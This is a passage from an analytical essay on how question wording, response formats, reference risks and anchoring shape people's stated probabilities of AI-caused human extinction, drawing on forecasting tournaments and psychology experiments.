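Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, mention a more extreme case involving percentages. Teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6% on average, when the actual figure was 0.04%. If 37% of them had answered "50%" to mean "I have no idea" and the rest had answered correctly, the average would have been about the same, so it may not reflect a belief that is 465 times too high.

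The same problem could affect the AI surveys, where the means are well above the medians. A minority who answered "50%" to mean "no idea" would raise the mean far more than the median, which is a reason to prefer the median. But a truly alarmed minority would have the same effect, so the gap could have either cause.

### Guessing from a few imagined cases

News coverage can explain why tornadoes seem deadlier than lightning, but not why estimates in general bunch together. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues compare two explanations for this bunching in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*. Both assume that people judge a probability by recalling a few cases. For example, someone wondering whether it will rain might recall several similar mornings and count how often it rained later.

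One explanation is that memory is noisy, so that each recalled case has some chance, d, of being the wrong way round: a dry day comes back as a wet one. The other, called the Bayesian sampler, assumes that people recall the cases correctly but allow for having so few of them. A person who draws one red ball from an unfamiliar urn shouldn't conclude that every ball in it is red, and a guess of 67% is more sensible than 100%. For simple events, both explanations predict the same average answer:

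average answer = (1 − 2d) × P + d

P is the probability the person would reach after bringing unlimited cases to mind. In the Bayesian sampler, d = b/(N + 2b), where N is the number of cases and b measures how strongly the person leans towards 50% before considering any. With b = 1 and a single red ball (N = 1), d is one third and the guess is 1 − d, or 67%.

Suppose, for illustration, that b = 1 and someone imagines 48 ways the century could go, none of which ends in extinction. Then d is 1/50, and the person answers 2%. If P were 1 in a million, the average answer would be 2.0001%, and if P were 1 in 1,000, it would be 2.1%. Average answers therefore level off at d as P falls. Along the log-odds line they keep falling, which is why a formula can in principle reverse that distortion. An answer of 2% here would indicate that P is small but give almost no information about how small, and no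 formula could recover that information.

The two explanations predict the same average answers, so Sundh and colleagues used the variation in people's answers to tell them apart. If people judge from small samples, their repeated answers to the same question should vary most for events near 50% and least for events near 0 or 100%. A model that adds random error of a fixed size predicts roughly equal variation everywhere. The answers varied most near 50%, as sampling predicts, and the shape of the curve favoured the Bayesian sampler, in which people draw a small number of cases and then adjust the estimate.

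Nobody can run this test on the published AI estimates, because it needs several independent answers to the same question from each person. XPT participants forecast more than once, but they read each other's arguments in between. A rougher check is to compare people by how much they have thought about the question. In the Bayesian sampler, a larger N means a smaller d, so if P is tiny, people who have thought more should give lower answers. In the AI Impacts survey, they gave higher ones. This is the opposite of what a floor alone would produce, but it doesn't refute the sampling explanation, because those people may have been more worried to begin with.

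The floor also can't explain the college graduates who answered "1 in 30 million". With b = 1, they would have had to imagine about 30 million cases to give an answer that low. They must have produced it some other way, perhaps by picking a number that seemed large enough, so a sampling model fitted to percentage answers may not apply to answers in another format.

### Overestimating a danger and taking it anyway

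People who overestimate how likely a danger is do not always avoid it. Whether they do depends largely on how they learned about the danger.

In the 1992 gambles, the students could read the odds on the screen. When people instead learn the odds by trying the options repeatedly, they tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. Barron and Yechiam describe an earlier experiment with two unmarked buttons. One always paid 3 points, and the other paid 32 points a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The gamble was worth slightly more on average, but people chose it on only 28% of trials. When the same amounts were losses, they chose the gamble on 60% of trials, risking a rare large loss to avoid a small certain one. The 1992 students, who were shown a 1% chance, tended to choose the gamble when it offered a large gain and the small certain loss when the gamble risked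 a large one.

Reliance on small samples may explain the reversal. An event with a 10% chance on each try has a 59% chance of not happening in five tries, so someone who relies on the last five outcomes will usually act as though it doesn't happen.

Barron and Yechiam asked for both a choice and a probability to find out whether people's beliefs are also too low in this situation. Twenty-four students chose between two buttons 100 times. One button always lost them 3 points. The other had a 15% chance of losing them 20 points and otherwise lost them nothing, so the average loss was the same. From the 51st round on, the students also estimated the chance that the 20-point loss would come up next, and their average estimate was 27%. They pressed the risky button 80% of the time, even though at that probability it would lose them an average of 5.4 points per press and they should have avoided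 it. Overweighting the 27% would only have made that button look worse.

The mismatch also appeared within individual students. For 15 of the 24, the estimate and the choices pointed in opposite directions. These 15 all overestimated how likely the loss was but chose as if it were rarer than it was. The two-stage account can't explain this if the estimates are the beliefs that went into the choices.

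Szollosi and colleagues found the same pattern but doubt that people were contradicting themselves. The researchers ran three versions of the experiment and looked at how each person's answers changed from round to round. About three quarters of the participants seemed to be looking for a sequence in a random series. These participants thought another large loss was unlikely just after one had occurred, then increasingly likely as time passed. If someone is trying to predict the next outcome, it makes sense to press the risky button whenever a loss doesn't seem due, which is most of the time. In all, 83% of participants were less likely to press the risky button on trials where they thought a loss was more likely.

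On this explanation, a person's estimates average too high because they vary widely and have more room to vary above 15% than below it. When the researchers asked participants afterwards how many large losses had come up, the average answer was about 15, and the true number was 18. Participants thus remembered slightly too few losses, even though their running estimates had been too high. Which figure counts as "the belief" depends on the question asked. Paying people for accurate estimates brought their running estimates closer to the truth.

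Barron and Yechiam also studied a real danger, questioning 85 Israeli students in 2002 about the suicide bombings of the previous two years. Students asked about their behaviour said they were more cautious the day after a deadly attack than after a day without one. Other students, asked about the risk, thought another attack was less likely the day after a deadly one. In fact, attacks were almost twice as common on the day after an attack, although the difference could have been chance. Someone who inferred the students' beliefs from their caution would have wrongly concluded that they thought another attack was more likely.

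Extinction fits neither type of experiment well, because researchers can't tell participants its true odds and participants can't learn its frequency from repeated experience. People do experience many years without an extinction, which could lead them to behave as if the chance were zero, whatever they say in a survey. A lack of precautions is therefore poor evidence that people consider the risk small.

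### Dividing a budget between existential risks

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) studies choices about extinction directly, in experiments with 2,072 people in total. Participants played a director with $100 million to spend on three independent threats to humanity. They saw how likely each disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. They had to divide the money to maximize the chance that none of the disasters would happen.

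The right answer is hard to see because humanity has to survive all three threats, so the chances of survival multiply. Elga and colleagues illustrate this with two threats that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 9% × 40%, or 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% gives 4% × 80%, or 3.2%, so the 5-point improvement helps more than the 40-point one. In general, the best plan favours threats where the current chance of survival is low relative to how much spending would raise it.

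In the first experiment, 783 people divided the budget too evenly. On a measure of spread where an equal three-way split scores 1.10, their divisions averaged 1.03, while the best divisions averaged 0.83. People responded fairly well to how much good the money would do, but far too little to the current chance of survival. When Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the data, the weight on the chance of survival was 0.97, whereas imitating the best plan required 3.63. Rewording the problem to emphasise survival didn't get rid of the pattern.

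The participants knew all the probabilities, so the mistake was in their choices, not their beliefs about the risks. But it isn't clear evidence of probability weighting, because people also spread money too evenly in other settings, and many find it hard to reason about probabilities multiplied together. The mistake may also matter less for real risks than in the experiment, where the chance of surviving a threat could be as low as 1%. If the risks are 3% and 0.4%, the chances of survival are 97% and 99.6%, and the same small reduction is worth only about 3% more when it goes to the larger risk. A policymaker who ignored the difference would lose little, as long as a dollar bought the same reduction in either risk.

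### Do people ignore AI risk until someone asks?

The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris suggest that people ignore tiny risks until a researcher raises them. They call this the "Heisenberg effect" of forecasting because the act of measuring is supposed to change the thing measured. If this happens with AI, surveyed researchers would rarely bring up extinction themselves but would give it a substantial probability when a questionnaire mentions it.

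Two surveys appear to show this. A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers by hand. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4% of 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came up in 10.6%, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and the effect on jobs in 7.1%. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, 58% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

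Karanam answers the question in the article's subtitle with "Our survey suggests not", but the two results are compatible even if nobody's beliefs changed when AI Impacts asked. A researcher could give AI a 5% chance of causing extinction and be nearly certain that it will spread misinformation. If asked what worries them most, they might well say misinformation, because it is already happening. They would then count towards both the 96.6% who didn't mention existential risk and the 58%.

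Asking people what worries them "most" leaves out their lesser worries. How much a danger worries someone depends on how likely it is, but also on how bad it would be, how soon it might come and whether they feel able to do anything about it. Another researcher might put extinction at 0.1% and still name it first because so much is at stake. Whether someone mentions a danger therefore can't establish how likely they think it is. Karanam does not present the answers as forecasts, and says that their value lies in showing how the people closest to the technology perceive its risks.

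The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4.0%, and disempowerment at 1.0%, though AI Impacts had put disempowerment and extinction in the same question. The percentages for all the topics add up to about 137%, so some answers must have counted under more than one heading, and the three topics together cover at most 8.4% of answers, a small minority. That figure is a share of answers, not a probability, so its closeness to the AI Impacts median of 5% is a coincidence.

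Asking for a probability has the opposite weakness. Everyone who reaches the question has to give a number, including people who had never considered the matter, and some will make one up on the spot. This could inflate the estimates, as the Heisenberg effect predicts, if the first number that comes to mind is too high. But we would then expect people who spend months thinking about extinction to give especially high answers. The XPT superforecasters spent months thinking about it, and their median ended up far below that of the AI researchers, who had only filled in a short questionnaire. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups and the events both differed.

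Researchers could ask a random half of a group for the probability of extinction, then ask everyone what worries them or how they would divide a safety budget. If the half who gave a probability worried more about extinction or put more money towards preventing it, this would suggest that the question itself had influenced them. To find out whether it had also made their beliefs less accurate, the researchers would need events with known probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute has proposed testing skilled forecasters in simulated worlds, where the organisers know the true chance of even a very rare event.

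The table sets out how each distortion would show itself and what the AI data contain so far.

| Possible distortion | Where it arises | Sign that would reveal it | Do AI data show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression from noise or lack of knowledge | Belief | On questions with known answers, people put rare events too high and common ones too low | Untested at such low probabilities; researchers who had thought more gave higher answers, which a floor alone would not produce |
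| Vivid or well-publicised dangers seem likelier | Belief | Among equally common events, those with more news coverage get higher estimates | Plausible, but nobody has a true rate to compare with |
| "50%" stands for "no idea" | Answer | Answers pile up at exactly 50%, and the same people can't defend the number | Unclear; means are well above medians, but real alarm would also cause that |
| Response format changes the number | Answer | The same people give very different probabilities in two formats | Yes: 2% and 1 in 30 million |
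| Wording changes the number | Answer | A narrower event gets a higher probability than a broader one that includes it | Yes: a mean of 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for AI in general |
| Probability weighting | Choice | People pay to avoid a risk as if it were larger than they believe it to be | No; the surveys and the XPT did not compare beliefs with such choices |
| Neglect of rare events after uneventful experience | Choice | People take few precautions against a risk they rate as substantial | Untested; few precautions could have other causes |
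| Spreading money too evenly | Choice | People who know all the probabilities still divide a budget badly | Yes, for hypothetical existential risks |
| Ignoring a risk until someone asks | Belief or choice | A random half who first estimate the risk then worry or spend more than the rest | Untested; the UCL answers fit this explanation and several others |

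## Choosing how people give their answer: percentages, ratios, frequencies and reference risks

The same college graduates gave both the 2% and the 1 in 30 million when the researchers asked in different ways, so differences in expertise can't explain the gap.

### The public survey in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed ordinary people about the same existential risks to compare their answers with those of its tournament participants. In the first survey, 912 college graduates answered in percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'.

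The institute then surveyed the same group again using a different form. Respondents first saw ten reference risks, which are events of known probability used for comparison. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

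In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the experiment. He said that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and that the institute had thought comparisons might help. He thought the result should make people hesitate to take the tournament's 0.3% or 3% as correct, because these respondents had started with roughly the same numbers.

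The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the second form both changed the response format and added reference risks, and no comparison group got only one of these changes. Participants were also answering the question for the second time, and some may have taken the repetition as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

The ratio of the AI median to the median for all causes hardly changed with the format. It was 40% when people answered in percentages and 50% when they used the "1 in X" format. In the tournament, it was 38% for the superforecasters and 50% for the experts. A ratio of medians isn't a share that any one person gave, but the format seems to affect how people compare AI with other dangers much less than it affects the probability they give for AI.

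The second answer is also hard to accept as what people believed all along, because few would settle on 1 in 15 million after comparing it with how long other mammal species last. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years. At that rate, the chance of dying out within the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is about 1 in 13,000, more than a thousand times what the college graduates gave for all causes together. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, which should lower their risk, but they also have nuclear weapons, which raise it.

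The institute later repeated the exercise with the lowest reference risks removed. According to Karger, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that they consider the risk very low. Either way, it is hard to tell from their answers whether they would put the risk at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100 million. Karger didn't say exactly how many respondents did this, so it is unclear how much of the overall drop such answers could explain.

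### What each format lets people say

Every response format makes some probabilities easier to express than others. The table shows the limits for someone who answers in whole numbers.

| Format | Lowest answer above zero | Log odds of that answer | Highest answer below certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 1% | −4.6 | 99% |
| x in 1,000 | 0.1% | −6.9 | 99.9% |
| x in 100,000 | 0.001% | −11.5 | 99.999% |
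| 1 in X | No limit | No limit | 50% |

Someone who believes the risk is one in a million but answers in whole percentages has to choose 0% or 1%, and 1% is 10,000 times too high. People can type decimals, and some tournament participants did. According to a reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the middle 90% of the XPT's experts and superforecasters, after leaving out seven people, gave answers on AI extinction from just under one in a million up to 37%. A determined forecaster can therefore give a tiny answer as a percentage, but a member of the public filling in a survey may never consider typing 0.0001%.

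The "1 in X" format has the opposite weakness, because it sets no lower limit on the probability. A respondent who doesn't think carefully about the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million can make the answer a hundred times smaller by typing two extra zeros. A hurried respondent could also mistake a larger X for a larger risk. Using only this format would be awkward for people who give the highest estimates, since whole numbers allow nothing between 1 in 2 and 1 in 1. The most worried person at the February 2026 summit of AI safety leaders answered 95%, which would be 1 in 1.05.

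Some questionnaires keep the percentage scale but magnify its low end by adding a second line that stretches 0 to 1% across the page. This gives people room for small answers without making them think in ratios. But if the finest mark is 0.01%, someone who thinks the risk is one in a million still has to choose between zero and an answer a hundred times too high. Respondents may also infer from the magnified line that the researcher expects a small answer. Neither AI Impacts nor the XPT used such a scale, so its effect on estimates of AI risk is unknown.

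Survey designers have to decide whether to allow an answer of zero. Zero can't be written as "1 in X", however large X is, and some forecasting platforms don't allow it in any format. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) describes a platform where forecasters spread their probability over a range of possible case numbers and could not give zero to any interval, even one they knew to be impossible. If the minimum were 1% and 20 intervals were impossible, every forecast would put at least 20% on things that can't happen. The paper proposes comparing this platform with one that accepts zero, and interviewing forecasters about why they do or don't give some probability to near-impossible events. The interviews would be especially useful for extinction risk, because "0%" can mean "impossible" or "too small to bother with", and an analyst has to treat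 those very differently.

### Reference risks as anchors

Reference risks can help people give more accurate estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so the error fell from at least a factor of 20 to a factor of 1.4.

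As Karger said, this example is one person answering one question. It also depended on a well-chosen comparison. The risk of death by lightning is within a factor of six of the right answer, and Rodriguez knew enough about both dangers to rank them. For AI, nobody knows which reference risk is close to the truth, and ranking extinction against a lightning death requires the same judgment that the respondent finds hard. The comparison raised the estimate in this example, so reference risks don't always lower estimates.

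People may move their estimates towards whatever number they see, even if it is uninformative, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The number it landed on strongly influenced their estimates.

Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, list four explanations, and they have different implications for a survey about AI:

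- People start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. A respondent who starts at 1 in 10 million would then end up too low, and one who starts at 50% too high.
- The anchor brings to mind memories that fit it. Reading about lightning deaths might make a respondent think of reasons why disasters are rare, which would change the belief itself, at least for a while.
- The anchor changes how large other numbers seem. Next to 1 in 300,000, an answer of 2% looks enormous, so the respondent picks a smaller number to express the same belief.
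- Respondents take the anchor as a hint about what the researcher considers reasonable. If they know little about the subject, this is a sensible thing to do.

The second answer deserves more trust than the first only if the comparison changes the belief or improves how people express it. A hint from the researcher adds no information when the researcher doesn't know the answer either.

Holm and colleagues also tested whether a more demanding response format weakens anchoring. They asked 732 people online about past hotel prices in Rome. Participants first said whether the average price was higher or lower than an anchor of either $134 or $546. They then either estimated the average directly or built a distribution of prices. The gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups was 2.4 times as large for direct estimates as for averages taken from the distributions. The distributions still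 leaned towards the anchors and were narrower than those of people who saw no anchor. Someone who has seen reference risks may therefore also seem more certain than they otherwise would.

The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris suggested eliciting tiny probabilities by naming a comparison, such as the risk of a lightning strike, and asking forecasters whether their own estimate is higher or lower. Holm and colleagues used the same form of question to create an anchoring effect, so with only one comparison, researchers can't tell whether an answer reflects the forecaster's belief or the anchor. The method could still work if researchers ask for many comparisons in a random order, since a consistent respondent should switch from "higher" to "lower" at about the same point each time.

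In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild controlled the information that people saw, so that each question had an unambiguous right answer. Laypeople could be highly accurate, but their accuracy depended strongly on the method. They did better when they drew the whole distribution in a graphical interface and the researchers calculated the statistics from it. This method suits quantities such as prices better than yes-or-no events, but a researcher could still ask for a distribution of the world's population in 2100 and read off the chance that it is below 5,000, the XPT's definition of extinction. If respondents build the distribution from 100 markers, though, the smallest chance they can show is again 1%.

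### Three explanations for the drop

The fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million has three main possible explanations. Percentages may push answers up, because people associate them with everyday chances and rarely go below 1%. The tiny reference risks may pull answers down. Or respondents may have only a vague belief that extinction is very unlikely, and pick whichever number seems to fit that belief on the form they are given.

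As an example of how loosely people can use such numbers, Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about whether AI will cause human extinction. When the interviewer asked whether that meant a 0% chance, Khan said it wasn't zero, but maybe 15%. Many people would call 15% alarming, so if someone can use it to express optimism, the number alone is a poor guide to how worried they are.

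An experiment could separate the explanations by randomly assigning people to different combinations of answer format and reference risks. One group would answer in percentages after seeing tiny risks written as percentages, including lightning (0.0003%) and a newborn becoming president (0.00001%). Another would answer as "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five on a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). A further comparison would make the lowest reference risk ten times smaller for some respondents than for others.

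| Explanation | Percentages with tiny reference risks | "1 in X" with common reference risks | Lowest reference risk ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages push answers up | Median stays near 2% | Median falls far below 2% | No change |
| Tiny reference risks pull answers down | Median falls far below 2% | Median stays near 2% | Answers fall somewhat |
| People mean only "very unlikely" | Many answers at or below the lowest risk shown | Many answers at or below the lowest risk shown | Many answers fall about tenfold |

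Real results would probably reflect a mixture of these explanations. Karger's account of people choosing the lowest remaining number supports the last row for at least some respondents. It doesn't fit a firm belief in 1 in 30 million, because shortening a list of examples shouldn't change such a belief.

The closest published work concerns everyday hazards. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three studies of risk ladders, which list familiar risks in order of likelihood. Participants estimated the chances of rare hazards on different numerical scales, including "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", and the choice of scale strongly affected the size of their estimates. Neither a ladder nor a simple set of comparison risks brought estimates on these two scales closer together. They should have done so if people had a clear belief and only needed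 help expressing it.

The reference risks alone probably didn't cause the drop in the XPT survey, because the answer format matters even when people have comparisons to guide them. But the reference risks probably contributed, since comparison risks also tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, while changing estimates for more common hazards less. The studies didn't include anything like extinction, so we can't tell from them how much of the 600,000-fold drop came from the format and how much from the reference risks.

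Lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. For rare hazards with known rates, reducing gross overestimates is an improvement. However, the ladders and comparison risks didn't bring participants' estimates into closer agreement with ratings of the same risks on other scales. We would expect closer agreement if the comparisons had helped people express what they knew. Any method that lowers answers will appear to work well when tested only on very rare events. If the true risk from AI is 5%, the same reduction would make the estimates worse.

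### Small numbers and large ones

The size of the numbers in a ratio can also affect how likely an event seems, an effect usually called ratio bias. In three experiments, Denes-Raj and colleagues found that people judged an unlikely event as less likely when its probability was given as 1 in 20 than when it was given as 10 in 200, although both are 5%. This held whether people made the judgment before or after learning the outcome.

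Ratio bias would make answers in the "1 in X" format slightly higher than answers in a format with larger numerators, such as "x in 100,000". If 1 in 20 feels less likely than 10 in 200, a respondent looking for a ratio that feels unlikely enough can stop at a smaller X, which is a higher probability. This is an inference, because the experiments asked people to judge ratios, not to come up with them. Still, the effect gives no reason to expect answers to fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

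Ratio bias is more of a problem for whoever reads the result. A report that AI has "a 1 in 50 chance" of causing extinction may sound less worrying than one that gives the same risk as "2,000 in 100,000".

### When 50% means "I don't know"

An answer of 50% may mean only "no idea", as it might have for the teenagers asked about their chance of dying. The response format affects how often this happens. One experiment compared asking for frequencies with the Karni mechanism, a popular way of paying people for their stated probabilities. When asked for frequencies, participants took less time, gave fewer answers of 50% and reported understanding the task better. Under the Karni mechanism, answers of 50% were more common among people with lower cognitive ability, which suggests that some of these answers reflected confusion.

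Asking for frequencies is natural when an event happens many times. It is easier to picture 3 out of 100 people like you having a car accident this year than a 3% chance of having one yourself. Human extinction can happen only once, so a frequency question has to be about imaginary worlds: "Of 1,000 worlds like ours, in how many does AI cause extinction by 2100?" This wording may make people less likely to say 50%, but they also have to decide what counts as a world like ours.

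Answers of 50% that mean "no idea" can't explain the drop in the public survey, because they would barely affect the median. If 10% of respondents had given such answers, removing them would move the median to what had been the 45th percentile. Only a very strange set of answers would have a 45th percentile of 1 in 30 million and a median of 2%.

The simplest remedy is to ask anyone who answers 50% whether they think the event is as likely to happen as not, or just don't know. Answers from people who don't know should go in a separate category, since dropping them silently would hide how many people had no opinion. These people may also answer differently in the "1 in X" format, where nobody associates any particular number with uncertainty. Some may type a large number because the question seems to call for one.

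### How often people are wrong at a million to one

An answer of 1 in 30 million expresses extreme confidence that extinction won't happen. In 1977 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people who express extreme confidence are right as often as their odds imply. Participants chose between two possible answers to a factual question, such as which of two causes of death is more common, then gave the odds that they had chosen correctly. On questions about causes of death, they were wrong roughly one time in five when they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, and still wrong roughly one time in ten when they gave odds of 1,000,000 to 1. Many were willing to bet money on their stated odds.

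People greatly overestimated deaths from botulism but greatly underestimated the chance that they themselves had made a mistake. No general rule about small probabilities covers both cases, so an analyst can't assume that every small stated probability is too high.

The finding doesn't mean that extinction has a one in ten chance of happening when someone calls it a million to one against. Half of the answers in those experiments were wrong by design, and people often misremember facts, whereas most imaginable disasters never happen. It does suggest that a tiny probability should allow for errors in the reasoning behind it. Take someone who has an argument that the risk from AI is 1 in 30 million, but sees a 10% chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk would be 1% in that case, the overall probability is

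0.9 × (1 in 30 million) + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 0.1%

Almost all of the result comes from the possibility of a flaw. To keep the total near 1 in 30 million, this person would need to put the chance of a flaw at about 1 in 300,000 or lower. Few arguments about the future of technology justify that much confidence. The calculation doesn't support 2% either, because the 1% is an assumption and the result rises and falls with it. But it does give interviewers a good reason to ask anyone who gives a very small probability how sure they are of their reasoning.

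### Would experts and superforecasters change their answers too?

The public experiment didn't include experts or superforecasters, whose estimates are the ones policymakers quote. The effect may be smaller for these groups. Most of the experts had thought about the risk before the tournament, so they may have arrived with a number in mind. Superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities and should be quicker to see that 2% and 1 in 50 are the same.

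That practice was on a different kind of question, though. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the research program behind superforecasting aimed to improve intelligence analysts' judgments, not to estimate extreme risks, so it needed questions that would resolve quickly.

The new format could also have had a far smaller effect on superforecasters and AI experts than on the public and still have changed their estimates greatly. If it had lowered the superforecasters' median a thousandfold, 0.38% would have become about 1 in 260,000. If it had also lowered the AI experts' median ten thousandfold, 3% would have become about 1 in 330,000, and the eightfold disagreement between the two groups would have disappeared. Nothing suggests that this would happen, but the tournament data can't rule it out.

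A later project gives better evidence that a small percentage from an experienced forecaster means something. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and they spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics answered 30%, close to the worried group's 40%. If the sceptics had meant 0.1% as a polite "no", they would probably have given a low answer to the longer question too. The two groups differed mainly on timing. At a constant rate, a 0.1% risk up to 2100 would add up to only about 1.3% over 1,000 years, so the sceptics must expect the danger to grow, or think the less extreme outcomes much more likely than extinction.

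In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the reference risks on experts or superforecasters, but might do so. Karger also described a large experiment, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, on how to ask about low and middling probabilities. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some methods seemed to produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether the difference would last. A search in December 2026 found no published results from that experiment, and no published test of the two formats on either group of forecasters.

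Researchers can run such a test before 2100 by asking about events whose rates they know and respondents don't, such as deaths from falling fridges. Karger proposes moving from there to harder cases. An intermediate question is how likely a random person will be to die from lightning 50 years from now. The present rate is relevant, but new technology could change it. If one format gave better answers at each step, that would be some reason to prefer it for AI, though it might not give better answers about an event that has never happened.

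### A procedure for collecting estimates

Until someone publishes that evidence, survey designers can't choose the right format in advance, but they can measure how much the format matters and publish the results. The following procedure does this with existing methods.

1. **Use two formats.** In a large survey, assign people at random to answer in percentages or as "1 in X". With a small panel, ask everyone in both formats, in random order and with other questions in between. Splitting 80 experts across two formats and three sets of reference risks would leave only about 13 people in each group. Accept decimals, and ask anyone who answers 0% whether they mean "impossible" or "too small to enter".

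2. **Vary the reference risks at random.** Give some people no reference risks, some a list that stops at 1 in 100, and some a list that goes down to 1 in 10 million. Explain that a computer picked the list at random. Holm and colleagues note that, in studies of what people would pay for goods, anchors that were openly random tended to have smaller effects.

3. **Ask for the order of magnitude first.** In a reply to Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, Stan Pinsent suggested asking whether the probability lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, then narrowing it down. This makes people think about the number of zeros before they choose digits. The list of ranges can distort answers too, however. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020), in *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation*, told people that a computer's bids in an auction were equally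 likely to fall anywhere in a given range, and most still reported beliefs that peaked somewhere inside it. On a list from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, a similar pull would favour answers around 1 in 10,000. Different respondents should therefore see lists with different lower ends, and every list needs an option for "less likely than any of these".

4. **Show the answer back in another format and let people change it.** Someone who entered 2% would see "1 in 50, or 2,000 in 100,000", and someone who entered 1 in 30 million would see "0.0000033%". Everyone should get this check. If only people with high answers had to reconsider, the check would push the median down. Pinsent also suggested comparing related answers. A person who gives 1% for all biological risks and 0.8% for natural pandemics should see that this makes natural pandemics responsible for 80% of the total.

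5. **Include questions with known answers.** These should range from very rare events to ones with a probability of 5% or 10%. If all of them were extremely rare, a format that lowered every answer would look accurate even if people understood it no better.

6. **Report the gap.** Publish the median for each format and each set of reference risks, together with the first answers and the share of people who changed theirs. Don't combine the formats into one figure. The ordinary average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is 1%, while their geometric mean is about 1 in 39,000, and neither describes what the respondents believe.

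For the public survey, the entry under the last step would list two medians for AI extinction by 2100: 2% when people answered in percentages without reference risks, and 1 in 30 million when they answered as "1 in X" after seeing ten reference risks. The second is about 600,000 times lower. If experts' answers differed by only a factor of two between formats, their percentages would be much easier to defend, although that agreement wouldn't prove them accurate.

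## Dividing the question into alternatives, causes and steps

A question about AI catastrophe covers many futures. Survey designers often divide it by listing outcomes, asking about each cause separately, or asking for the probability of each step toward a disaster. Dividing the question can make people think of things they would otherwise miss, but it also changes their answers, even when the response format stays the same.

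### The pull towards equal shares

Someone who has no idea which of five outcomes will happen may give each of them 20%. If the list had seven outcomes, the same person might give each about 14%. People who know something about the subject often still start near equal shares and adjust too little. The probability they give an outcome then depends partly on how many others appear beside it, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. A simple way to describe it is

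answer = (1 − λ) × belief + λ × k/n

Here n is the number of options on the list, k is the number that make up the event of interest, and λ (lambda) is the strength of the pull, from 0 for no effect to 1 for someone who divides 100% equally among the options.

The outcome question in the AI Impacts survey had five options, one of which was "extremely bad". If λ is 0.1, a researcher who believes the chance of that outcome is 1% will answer 0.9% + 2%, or 2.9%. If the survey had split that option into extinction, permanent disempowerment and other extreme harm, three of the seven options would be extremely bad, and the same researcher's answers to them would add up to 5.2%.

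A direct question about extinction has only two possible outcomes, so the equal share is 50% and this researcher would answer 5.9%. Partition dependence therefore predicts higher answers to the direct question than to the five-way one. As predicted, the mean was higher for the first extinction question (16.2%) than for the outcome question (9%). But both medians were 5%, and if partition dependence had affected most researchers, the median would have been higher for the direct question too. A minority who answered "50%" because they had no idea would explain the figures better.

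### A dispute about three scenarios

In November 2025, people argued publicly about the choice of options in a survey question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) had reported results from LEAP, a panel of AI experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capabilities by the end of 2030. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which left 49% for moderate.

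A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the lowest option, "slow", still required substantial progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could unload the dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected almost no progress had to assign their percentages to it anyway. The critic also worried that calling this scenario "slow" would make people think of it as the least that could happen.

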